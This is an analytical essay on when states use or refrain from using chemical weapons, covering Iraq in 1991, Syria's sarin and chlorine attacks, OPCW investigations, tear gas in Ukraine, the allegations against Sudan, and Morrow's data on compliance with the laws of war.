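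Israel was a separate deterrent. It has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, but Saddam assumed it had them, and had said in private that Israel would threaten the Arabs with "the atomic bomb" in a major war. He fired missiles with conventional warheads at its cities partly to provoke a response that would split the Arab states from the coalition. Gas would have been more likely to provoke one, but far riskier. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, said publicly during the war that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons. If any threat of mass destruction restrained Saddam, Israel's was more believable than Washington's, because the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in October 1990 that Washington had no plans to answer gas with nuclear weapons.

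Disrupted command and poor weapons explain why Iraq used no gas on the battlefield in 1991 better than they explain why it fired no chemical missiles. Only Saddam could authorise chemical use, and coalition bombing had cut many of the links between Baghdad and the front. Iraqi supplies were breaking down, the ground war was over within days, and coalition troops had good protective equipment, so gas would have gained Iraq little. Kamel's assurances deserve little trust, because officials around Saddam had learned not to bring him bad news. But these problems did not stop Iraq from launching conventional missiles throughout the war.

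### Sarin against the rebels

Within days of the defeat, Shia rebels in the south and Kurds in the north rose against the government, which lost control of all but two provinces. Early on 7 March 1991 an Iraqi official asked permission to use "liquids" on rebels around the city of Najaf. Kamel ordered his staff to prepare VX, but they had none. They rejected mustard because the coalition might detect its lasting traces, and settled on sarin. Helicopters flew dozens of sorties against rebels around Karbala. One participant estimated that they dropped ten to twenty sarin bombs, while other reports give as many as 32.

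The attack largely failed. The bombs were designed for jets, which the ceasefire had grounded, and most of them probably did not work when dropped from helicopters. Kamel's office called angrily to demand further measures. Over the next two weeks the air force dropped more than 200 tear gas bombs instead. Trailers of mustard bombs also reached the base, but nobody unloaded them because the coalition might find out.

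The Iraq Survey Group pieced this together in 2003 and 2004 from interviews with members of the chemical programme. Their accounts are fairly credible because they incriminated themselves and agreed on the main facts, but the group found no written order. Refugees and deserters had reported chemical attacks at the time. American intelligence warned on 8 March 1991 that Iraq was considering "special ordnance" for the southern city of Hilla, according to the US Department of Defense's *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000). The number of people the sarin killed is unknown.

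Within about six weeks, Saddam Hussein held back gas from the coalition, which could destroy him, and approved its use against rebels, who could not. His attitude to the weapon cannot have changed in that time. The rebels had no protection and, once the coalition had stopped fighting, threatened his survival more directly than it did. Both a larger gain from using gas (g) and less fear of punishment therefore pushed him towards use. The documents do not show how much each mattered.

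The choice of agent shows that Saddam still feared the coalition, whose troops were inside Iraq. His officials picked a gas that was harder to detect, but they did not give up gas. The prospect of a foreign reaction affected him much as it had Mussolini, who changed the timing and place of his attacks when foreigners protested. It might have restrained Saddam more if discovery had been certain. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he still believed afterward that his special weapons had helped to crush the southern revolt.

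## Chemical weapons use under the 1997 convention

Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s pushed governments to finish a treaty they had been negotiating for years. They agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, it came into force in 1997, and it now has 193 members. Members promise never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances. The convention allows no reservations to its articles, so members cannot keep the right to retaliate in kind, which many governments had reserved when they joined the Geneva Protocol. In May 1991, less than three months after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would give up chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, once the treaty was in force.

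Members also have to declare and destroy their stocks, so they lose the means to retaliate as well as the right. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the destruction. Its director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, announced in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) that members had destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023. A member can still withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but none has. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

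A member that obeys the convention has no chemical weapons to retaliate with, and the armed groups that governments fight in civil wars seldom have any. Almost every attack that breaks the convention is therefore against an adversary who cannot retaliate in kind. The convention bans use against anyone, so it also protects a government's own citizens, unlike the Geneva Protocol, which did not protect the Iraqi Kurds.

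### What took the place of retaliation

Article X of the convention provides for members to help one another with protective equipment and training, which reduces what an attacker can gain from using gas. Arias reported in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that a fund for Ukraine under this article had received €8.2 million and spent €3.4 million, partly on the safety of first responders.

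The rest of the system depends on how other members respond to the attacker. Under Article IX, a member can demand an explanation from another and require an inspection at short notice, although nobody requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. If a member does not correct a breach, the others can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures against it or take the case to the UN Security Council.

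In the inequality used earlier, that leaves only c, the other deterrents, to outweigh the gain g. For leaders with no scruples about the weapon, c is roughly the chance q that investigators will convincingly blame them, multiplied by the punishment S that follows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that g = 2 and S = 5. The expected punishment is 1.5 when q = 0.3, which is too little to outweigh the gain, but 2.5 when q = 0.5, which is enough.

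An attacker can also choose a weapon that lowers both the chance of punishment, q, and its severity, S. Suppose using a nerve agent would gain the attacker 3 but carry a 0.8 chance of a punishment of 5. The expected punishment is 4, which exceeds the gain, so the attacker does not use it. If using chlorine would gain only 1 but carry a 0.2 chance of a punishment of 3, the expected punishment is 0.6, so the attacker uses it. The Syrian government's conduct after 2013 looks much like this example.

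### Ghouta and the declared stockpile

Syria was one of the last states in the Middle East to stay outside the convention. *The World's Red Line* (Richard Price, 2013) describes Syria's argument that it could keep weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent until Israel gave up its suspected nuclear arsenal. In the civil war that began in 2011, President Bashar al-Assad's forces used chemical weapons on Syrians instead. No investigator has reported a Syrian gas attack on Israel, although Israeli aircraft bombed Syrian targets for years. Israel could have retaliated with far worse weapons, but gas would also have been of little use against aircraft.

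Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. UN inspectors already in the city to investigate earlier allegations confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. The American government counted 1,429 dead, while French intelligence, working mainly from videos, could confirm at least 281. Western governments blamed Assad, while Syria and Russia, his main ally, blamed the rebels.

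President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and he now prepared air strikes. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part. Two days later Obama asked Congress to approve the strikes, but he seemed likely to lose the vote. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention on 14 September. By mid-2014 ships had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have verified the destruction of those chemicals and of all 27 production plants that Syria declared.

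Assad gave up most of his arsenal under threat of American conventional bombing, though there was no prospect of retaliation in kind. The threat may not have been decisive, since Congress might well have refused to authorize the strikes. Assad also depended on Russia for weapons and Security Council vetoes, and Moscow had proposed the disarmament. It is unclear from the record whether he was more anxious to satisfy Washington or Moscow, but either way the pressure came from a third party.

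### Chlorine, and sarin again

Syrian government helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns in 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country. Chlorine has many lawful uses, such as purifying water, so any government can keep it. It becomes a chemical weapon under the convention when somebody uses it to harm people. In allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, the chemical weapons researcher Anneleen van der Meer explains that chlorine seldom kills but spreads panic and drives people into the open, where conventional weapons can hit them. It also evaporates quickly in the heat, which helps an attacker avoid detection.

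Two international bodies investigated who was responsible. The Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism in 2015, and Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW voted to set up their own Investigation and Identification Team. It works to the standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. Between them, the two bodies have attributed these attacks to the Syrian government:

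| Date | Place | Agent | Body, and year of its finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | chlorine | UN–OPCW mechanism, 2016 |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin and Qmenas | chlorine | UN–OPCW mechanism, 2016 |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | chlorine | OPCW team, 2026 |
| 24 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | sarin | OPCW team, 2020 |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | chlorine | OPCW team, 2020 |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | sarin | UN–OPCW mechanism, 2017 |
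| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | chlorine | OPCW team, 2021 |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | chlorine | OPCW team, 2023 |

The two bodies also attributed several mustard gas attacks to Islamic State, the armed group that then held much of eastern Syria. Neither body investigated responsibility for Ghouta, the deadliest attack of the war.

The attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. On 7 April 2017 the United States, on President Donald Trump's orders, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which, according to Washington, the aircraft had taken off. Trump's ambassador to the UN had said on 30 March that removing Assad was no longer an American priority. Her statement did not prompt Assad's return to sarin, because his forces had used it at Ltamenah six days earlier.

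The OPCW team concluded that a helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma, near Damascus, and that the gas killed 43 people. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged. Two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the organisation's reasoning about how the cylinders got there. The team considered these alternatives and rejected them. A day after the attack, the rebels who held the town agreed to leave. On 14 April, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons programme.

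### Which costs changed Assad's conduct, and for how long

The pressure of 2013 had the largest effect. It forced Assad to give up his declared stockpile, and more than three and a half years passed before the next sarin attack that investigators have attributed to him. But he was using chlorine within eight months. The gap in sarin attacks may be partly due to the loss of most of his stocks, though he had hidden enough to start again.

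The 2017 strike did not stop the chlorine attacks, and the next one attributed to the government came ten months later. But no investigator has attributed a sarin attack to the government after Khan Shaykhun. Douma was the last chemical attack that investigators have attributed to it. The larger strike of 2018 may have deterred further attacks, or Assad may have had less to gain from gas because his army, with Russian air support, had by then retaken most of the territory it would recover. In 2019 the United States accused his forces of using chlorine that May near Kbana, in the north-west, but did not strike. The OPCW was still collecting information about that incident in early 2026.

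Diplomatic penalties achieved less. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites connected with the Ltamenah attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 member states suspended its voting rights. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, although the government still had not revealed what it had hidden. Assad fled to Russia in December 2024 because he had lost the war.

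### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The new Syrian government gave inspectors the access Assad had refused. The inspectors now think more than 100 places, besides the 26 Syria declared, may have been connected with chemical weapons. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 of these, and that month they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The OPCW had resolved seven of the 26 problems with Syria's original declaration that it had reported since 2014.

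In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It was the first verified destruction there since 2014. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. In October, 18 people, including Syrian officers, were in custody awaiting trial, according to ABC Color's *Siria y la OPAQ trabajan en una hoja de ruta* (2026).

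Evidence can still disappear even when a government cooperates. Former officials had told inspectors of 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to secure them. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where the inspectors saw parts that might have come from them. The army opened an investigation.

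Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts how the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026. Six weeks earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had still not completed any of the three tasks set in 2020. The members cited "a significant change in circumstances", as quoted in L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Restoring rights to the government that replaced the offender is reasonable, but the suspension never brought the offender back into compliance.

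The find in May also shows how little inspectors can prove without access. The OPCW knew for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete but could not say where the missing weapons were. Assad could keep a reserve of banned munitions and face only a suspension and a long correspondence.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The best-established Russian use of chemicals in Ukraine involves CS, a tear gas. The convention allows police to use it, but Article I forbids its use as a method of warfare. One reason for the rule is that soldiers under attack cannot quickly tell tear gas from something deadlier. OPCW experts have made three visits to assist Ukraine, and laboratories confirmed CS in several battlefield samples. The OPCW's reports on those visits did not identify who had used it, because the organization has a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria.

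In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, carried out with OPCW assistance. It concerns a single attack in September 2024, when a drone dropped a gas grenade into a Ukrainian position (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Investigators found a video of a drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel and linked the weapon to Russian forces. The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy called the video post a fabrication (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

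Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases of Russian munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW has published no finding that confirms either Ukraine's total or the use of chloropicrin. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. In July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own, and it was still discussing the terms with the OPCW in March 2026.

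Tear gas is only a loose example of asymmetric use, because Ukraine could easily obtain it too. If Ukraine has refrained, as it maintains, the reason is more likely its dependence on Western governments than a lack of gas. Russia gains militarily because the gas forces soldiers out of trenches and buildings into the line of fire. It also risks little further punishment, since Ukraine's allies had already imposed heavy sanctions over the invasion and had few penalties left that they were willing to add for tear gas. On 25 November 2026, 34 states and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

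Nerve agents are a better test of the reciprocity account. Ukraine has none, and no OPCW finding points to Russian use of them at the front. Britain says that Russia kept such agents after declaring its stocks destroyed, and that its operatives used one in a 2018 attack in Salisbury, in southern England, that led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not name the culprit. If Britain is right, Russia could have used nerve agents in Ukraine without fear of retaliation in kind, but has held back. President Joe Biden's warning in March 2022 that NATO would respond to chemical attacks may have helped deter it. Russian commanders may also have expected little advantage from nerve agents against an army that had protective equipment and was already losing many soldiers to shells and drones.

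Five European governments concluded in February 2026 that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, said that killing someone with any toxic chemical breaches the convention, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory. The OPCW has not itself established what killed Navalny.

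### The accusations against Sudan

Sudan joined the convention in 1999. Its army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In May 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons, and announced sanctions. UA.News' *Sudan excluded from chemical weapons ban governing body* traces the charge to a January 2025 *New York Times* report, in which American officials alleged at least two chemical attacks on the RSF during 2024.

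More evidence appeared in September 2026. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and found credible and consistent evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals. Their strongest case was at the Al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum, which the RSF held in September 2024. Two witnesses described a military aircraft overhead, objects like barrels, and strange smells. About 20 workers had trouble breathing. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) notes that the team did not conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons and could not identify the substance. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* also described documents about an army chlorine programme. According to allAfrica, the material came from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency. This is a reason for caution because several governments in the region have taken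 sides in the war.

The OPCW has not confirmed any use of chemical weapons in Sudan. Some members have asked the Sudanese government for clarification under Article IX. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias in 2026, told the annual conference on 24 November that her staff still lacked sufficiently detailed information, and asked governments with evidence to submit it, confidentially if necessary. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that she also offered technical help to Sudan's own inquiry. Arias had explained in March that his staff had no authority to investigate such a case on their own initiative.

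Sudan denies the charge. Its state news agency presented Dallafior's remarks as proof that the accusers had no evidence, and its health ministry reported finding no chemical contamination anywhere in the country. The Sudanese delegation said Washington had not answered an offer to let experts investigate on the ground. The ministry is part of the accused government, so its report is weak evidence. But the United States imposed sanctions eighteen months before Dallafior's appeal, and whatever evidence it relied on has evidently not reached the OPCW in enough detail for others to test it.

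Sudan lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council at the same conference. Several reports linked this to the accusations, but Rwanda, which had not been accused, lost its seat too. African states share their seats by agreement, so the change is weak evidence that Sudan was being punished.

### Has the norm weakened?

Price, a political scientist and the author of *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argued in October 2013 that Ghouta had strengthened the taboo. He held that a norm can survive violations, depending on how the violator justifies himself and how others react. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, governments and the public were far angrier than they had been over Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, and Syria joined the convention. He saw no rush by other states to copy Assad. He also pointed out that gas had moved governments to intervene when about 100,000 deaths from conventional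 weapons had not.

Some of this still holds. Syria under Assad, Russia and Sudan have all denied the accusations, and none has defended gas as a legitimate weapon. But denial is weaker evidence of a taboo than Price suggests. Leaders who feel no revulsion at gas will also deny using it if an admission would bring sanctions or embarrass an ally. Mussolini's government also denied its gas attacks in Ethiopia while they were under way. Private records showing that leaders rejected gas as wrong would be better evidence, but so far nobody has produced any from Damascus, Moscow or Khartoum.

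His remark about copycats has held up less well, though it was partly right. Most governments at war since 2013 have faced no credible charge of using gas. Still, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Arias expressed great concern at the growing number of allegations worldwide, and Britain told the November 2026 conference that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention. In Harding's *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (2026), people who had investigated the Sudanese case said they feared other governments would copy Syria. The alleged Sudanese method, dropping chlorine from aircraft, resembles Assad's, but that does not prove Sudan copied him, because chlorine is cheap and easy to get.

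Critics can cite Assad's career as evidence that he could withstand the consequences of using gas. He ruled for eleven years after Ghouta, and two rounds of missile strikes did his army little lasting harm. The gas at Douma probably hastened the surrender his troops were fighting for. Price had warned that violations would become routine if nobody upheld the taboo, and after 2018 nobody was willing to use force over chlorine in Syria.

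The critics' case is weaker on the scale of the attacks. None of the later attacks that investigators attributed to the government killed nearly as many people as the American count for Ghouta, and most used chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin. Assad's forces kept killing large numbers of civilians by other means, so the drop in deaths from gas does not reflect new concern for their lives. The loss of his declared stocks and the risk of another foreign strike probably both contributed. After 2013, people in rebel areas were at less risk from sarin, but gas attacks on them continued.

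Other sceptics questioned the value of the special outrage over gas. The political scientist John Mueller doubted that gas was any worse than a rifle. Charli Carpenter worried that the focus on gas might have made it easier to get away with massacres with conventional weapons. Price replied that nobody had shown governments would have done more about those massacres if they had ignored the gas. His reply is fair, but it addresses only what other governments neglected, and Carpenter was also worried about what Assad felt free to do.

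The weakest part of the system is q, the chance of convincingly assigning blame. The OPCW team took until January 2026 to attribute the attack on Kafr Zeita, more than nine years after it happened and a year after Assad had fled. Outside Syria there is no such team unless members vote to create one. In November 2026 Britain asked them to create one for Ukraine. In October, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Dallafior warned that late payment of dues, above all by the United States, might force the OPCW to cut back its work, including its missions to Syria.

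## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below begins with cases in which a state broke a ban, in the rows from Ethiopia to Ukraine. In the next five rows, states that had gas refrained from using it. The last four rows concern nuclear weapons, which no treaty barred the United States from using in those wars.

| Case | Could the victim retaliate in kind? | Victim's protection | Treaty binding both sides? | Pressure on the user | Costs from outside | Outcome |
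|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–39 | No | Almost none | Yes | Some in December 1935, little after May 1936 | Sanctions over the invasion, none over gas | Used gas |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Poor | Not the Geneva Protocol | Severe at Yichang, often light elsewhere | League condemnation, American threats from 1942 | Used gas and germs |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Barely, and late | Poor at first | Yes | Severe for most of the war | Mild condemnation, export controls | Used gas on a growing scale |
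| Iraq against its Kurds, 1987–88 | No | None | No | Severe until the ceasefire with Iran, then light | Speeches | Used gas on villages |
| Iraq against Shia rebels, 1991 | No | None | No | Extreme | Coalition troops nearby | Used sarin, mostly without effect |
| Syria against rebel areas, 2013–18 | No | Little | Syria only, from September 2013 | Severe at first | Threat of bombing, then two missile strikes | Gave up most of its sarin, turned to chlorine |
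| Russia against Ukraine, since 2022 | Tear gas yes, nerve agents no | Good | Yes | Heavy losses, no threat of collapse | Sanctions already in place | Used tear gas |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Good | Yes | Extreme for each in turn | Risk to allies | Held back |
| Italy against Britain, 1940–43 | Yes | Good | Yes | Severe | None on record | Held back |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Yes | Good | No | Extreme by 1944 | None on record | Held back, bar a few incidents |
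| United States against Japan (gas), 1943–45 | Barely, but Germany could until May 1945 | Partial | No | Heavy losses while winning | British objections, loss of prestige | Held back |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | Yes, though Washington had ruled it out | Good | Yes | Extreme | Threat to remove the regime | Held back |
| United States against Japan (atomic), 1945 | No | None | No ban existed | Heavy losses while winning | Little | Dropped two bombs |
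| United States against China and North Korea (nuclear), 1950–58 | No, but the Soviet Union could | Troops dug in | No | Severe in late 1950 | Allies' objections | Held back |
| United States against Vietnamese Communists (nuclear), 1954 and 1968 | No, but their allies could | Forest cover | No | Limited | Risk of a wider war | Held back |
| United States against Iraq (nuclear), 1991 | No | Dispersed troops | No | Light | Hard to judge | Held back |

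Spain's gas attacks in Morocco and Italy's in Libya would add two breaches against people who had no gas weapons. Sudan is not included because no inspector has confirmed the accusations against its army.

### Weakness permits a breach but does not ensure one

The most consistent feature of the breaches is that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Ethiopia, China, the Kurds, the Iraqi Shia and the Syrian rebels had no gas, and Iran had too little to matter. Ukraine could easily have obtained tear gas, but not nerve agents. No state in the table used lethal gas on a large scale against an enemy with a serious stock of its own.

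Stronger states also held back from using such weapons against several enemies that were just as weak. Japan could hardly have retaliated in kind if the United States had used gas in the summer of 1945, and China, North Korea, the Vietnamese Communists and Iraq had no nuclear weapons when the United States considered using its own. An enemy's weakness therefore allows a state to break a ban but is not enough to cause it to.

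The ability to retaliate does not guarantee safety either. The table omits the First World War because both sides had chemical industries, but Germany attacked with chlorine in 1915 knowing that its enemies could produce gas of their own, which they later did. A government may accept retaliation if it expects a large enough gain.

In all four cases in which a state spared an enemy without the weapon, that state was the United States. This partly reflects the openness of American archives, but it also means that the evidence for restraint towards the weak comes from one rich democracy with other ways of winning. In Korea and Vietnam, the enemy had a nuclear-armed ally. Japan after the German surrender and Iraq in 1991 had no obvious protector, but the United States was already winning both of those wars.

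No state in the table was close to defeat and still spared a helpless enemy. Japan in 1944, Germany in 1945 and Iraq in the Gulf War all held back while losing, but their enemies could have done them terrible harm. When Saddam Hussein faced rebels who could not do such harm, he approved sarin within days. American forces were in serious trouble in Korea late in 1950, but the survival of the United States was not at stake. It is unknown how well a taboo would restrain a government that expected to fall.

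### Poor protection and missing friends

Most victims who could not retaliate also had no masks, shelters or warning. The enemies whom Italy, Japan and Iraq spared had good protective equipment as well as gas of their own. Either fact could explain why some were gassed and others were not, because gas is more useful against people with poor protection and less risky to use against people who cannot retaliate. Both weaknesses usually come from the same lack of industry and money.

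To separate the effect of protection from that of the ability to retaliate, we would need victims who had protection but no gas, or gas but no protection. Ukraine is closest to the first case. Russia's apparent restraint with nerve agents there fits the view that protection matters, but Ukraine's powerful supporters may also explain it. Iran's small stock of gas did not restrain Iraq, but that is little evidence of what a large stock would have done.

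The effect of having allies is also hard to separate from the other factors. Ethiopia and Iran were isolated, and the Kurds had only Iran. China gained a powerful ally in December 1941, but Japanese gas attacks declined only once American forces were near Japan. An ally seems to protect a weak state only if the ally can act and the attacker believes it will.

Treaty status does little to distinguish the breaches from the cases of restraint. The Geneva Protocol bound both Italy and Ethiopia, as it did Iraq and Iran, while neither Japan nor the United States had ratified it when they refrained from using gas on each other. Treaties may still matter indirectly, by giving other governments grounds to object. But outside pressure changed conduct most when it was tied to the weapon itself. Assad gave up most of his sarin under the threat of bombing in 2013, whereas Italy would have faced the same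 sanctions if it had invaded Ethiopia without gas.

Pressure on the attacker is also only a partial explanation. It may lead an army to start using a banned weapon, but an army used to the weapon can keep using it after the pressure has gone. Iraq turned to gas while Iran was advancing, and Japan used it to save its garrison at Yichang. But Italy went on gassing Ethiopians after declaring victory, and Iraq gassed Kurdish villages after its war with Iran had stopped.

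### Morrow's count of twentieth-century wars

The cases in the table were included because they are famous, well documented or instructive, so they cannot show how often states break weapons bans. James Morrow compiled a list of wars without regard to the outcome, for a study that Chilton calls the most comprehensive empirical exploration of when the laws of war restrain states. Morrow's detailed figures for chemical and biological weapons are in a draft of his book, which he presented at a New York University seminar. The draft appears in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009).

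Morrow took the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and divided each into pairs of enemies that actually fought each other. He and his assistants then judged how each side had treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. They scored the seriousness and the frequency of violations over the whole war, and Morrow combined these scores into four levels:

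- Full compliance means that the sources report no violations.
- High compliance means only minor violations, or major ones that were infrequent.
- Low compliance means frequent major violations by a side that had not wholly abandoned the rule.
- Noncompliance means major violations on such a scale that the rule had no force.

Of 947 judgements, 41 per cent were full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent noncompliance. Morrow leaves declarations of war out of most of his analysis because a victim cannot answer one in kind. The counts for the other eight subjects were:

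| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Only one side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 14 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 6 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 33 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 22 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 17 |
| The wounded | 59 | 57 | 17 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 3 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 9 |

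Chemical and biological weapons have easily the best record. Neither side used them in 79 of the 102 pairs, while at least one side mistreated civilians in nearly every war. Some of the gap comes from Morrow's method. He counts both sides as having complied if the specialist histories mention no gas, but on most other subjects he drops a pair when he has no information on either side. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

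He attributes the good record mostly to commanders' control over gas, and little to horror of it. A soldier can loot a house or shoot a prisoner on his own initiative, but he cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. When individuals break a rule, the other side cannot easily tell whether the enemy government has abandoned it, and mutual suspicion can then lead both armies to break it. Gas causes less of this confusion. The Japanese general staff seems to have had a similar worry in 1944, when it recalled gas munitions from the front partly so that no isolated unit could start a gas war by itself.

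Breaches of the chemical and biological ban were also unusually one-sided. In 14 of the 23 pairs with a breach, or about 61 per cent, only one side broke the rule. That share was 58 per cent for conduct at sea and 55 per cent for bombing, but only 22 per cent for prisoners and 10 per cent for civilians. The three subjects with high shares all involve equipment that many states lacked. An army without aircraft cannot bomb a city in return, though it can still abuse prisoners. The nine pairs in which both sides used gas probably come mostly from the First World War.

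One-sided use fits both the reciprocity account and Morrow's theory. In his model, two states can uphold a rule by threatening to break it in return if each would lose more from the other's violations than it would gain from its own. If only one can gain by breaking the rule, the agreement is unlikely to last. He lists Japan's gas attacks on China from July 1937 among the early, unexpected violations, and attributes them to the strategic advantage Japan had because China lacked chemical weapons to match them.

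He also looked for retaliation that broke a different rule, such as abusing prisoners in response to gas attacks, and found no regular pattern. The test is weak and could have missed individual cases. Still, if victims seldom make up for a missing weapon by breaking a different rule, lacking gas weakens their ability to deter.

Morrow's result on relative power seems to count against the reciprocity account, on which one might have expected strong states to break the rules against weak ones far more often. Stronger states complied slightly less than weaker ones when the violator had not ratified the relevant treaty, and ratification by both sides removed almost all of that difference. Power had no substantial effect compared with the subject of the rule or the enemy's own conduct.

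### Why Morrow's result is not a direct test

Morrow assumed that any state could have made chemical and biological weapons, even if it had none. Ethiopia and China therefore appear in his data as states that could have retaliated and did not. This assumption makes sense for his question, whether conduct matched the treaties, but it means that a state that had gas and held it back gets the same score as a state that had none, and the reciprocity account depends on that distinction.

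His measure of power cannot fill the gap because it compares the overall strength of the two sides, and a strong country can lack gas while a weaker one has it. He also estimated the effect of power across all eight subjects together, so the result mostly reflects how armies treated prisoners, civilians and the wounded. Power might matter a great deal for gas and hardly at all for the rest, and the average would not show it.

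The coding also loses detail. Morrow lists the most lopsided pairs, in which one side largely obeyed a rule while the other massively broke it. The only pair listed for gas is Belgium and Germany in the First World War. Italy and Ethiopia appear for bombing but not for gas, and Japan and China do not appear at all, which suggests that his coders rated Italian and Japanese gas attacks below the worst level. Most of the recent victims are missing because the data cover only wars between states and end in 1991. This excludes Iraq's own Kurdish citizens, the Shia rebels and everyone Assad's forces gassed.

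The IILJ draft needs some care because it was unfinished. Morrow counts seventeen unexpected early violations in one passage and nineteen in another, while the accompanying list has seventeen. The published versions broadly agree with it. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports that compliance is lower on subjects where individual soldiers have more scope to break the rules, and that ratification by both sides strengthens reciprocity. It also finds that democracies which ratify a treaty are more likely to comply, while ratification makes no difference to other governments. *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (Morrow 2014), a chapter of the finished book, again tests whether the two sides' conduct moves together and whether violations come early or late, but Morrow does not list relative power among its key questions. The gas counts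 and the finding on power come from the draft and are best treated as provisional.

Even with these limits, the data show that states do not break the gas ban whenever an enemy looks weak. Many of the 102 pairs were unequal, and gas appeared in fewer than a quarter of them. But the data cannot show how many pairs included one side that had gas, had a use for it, and faced an enemy with none. Without that number, enemies who could retaliate cannot be fairly compared with those who could not.

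### The wars in which nobody used gas

According to Price, in "scores of wars" a state with chemical weapons fought an enemy without them and still did not use them. There can hardly have been that many such wars between states, since Morrow's list for the whole century has 102 pairs of enemies, a large share of them from the two world wars. Price must also be counting civil and colonial wars, for which nobody has published a comparable list.

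*Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 essay by Price and Tannenwald, names five wars besides the American campaign in the Pacific as prominent cases in which states withheld gas although nobody threatened retaliation in kind. They are the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria (which the essay treats as one case), the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The essay does not argue each case individually. A war counts as a case of restraint only if it involved a state that had gas, had a plausible use for it and had little to fear in return.

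Italy also fought in Spain but did not use gas there. Mussolini began helping Franco's rebels in 1936, when his air force was still dropping mustard gas in Ethiopia, so neither a lack of gas nor a general dislike of it explains the difference. Retaliation may have been possible in Spain, since the government held much of the country's industry and received arms from the Soviet Union, which had gas of its own. Italy may also have had other reasons, since it was fighting beside Spaniards in their own country.

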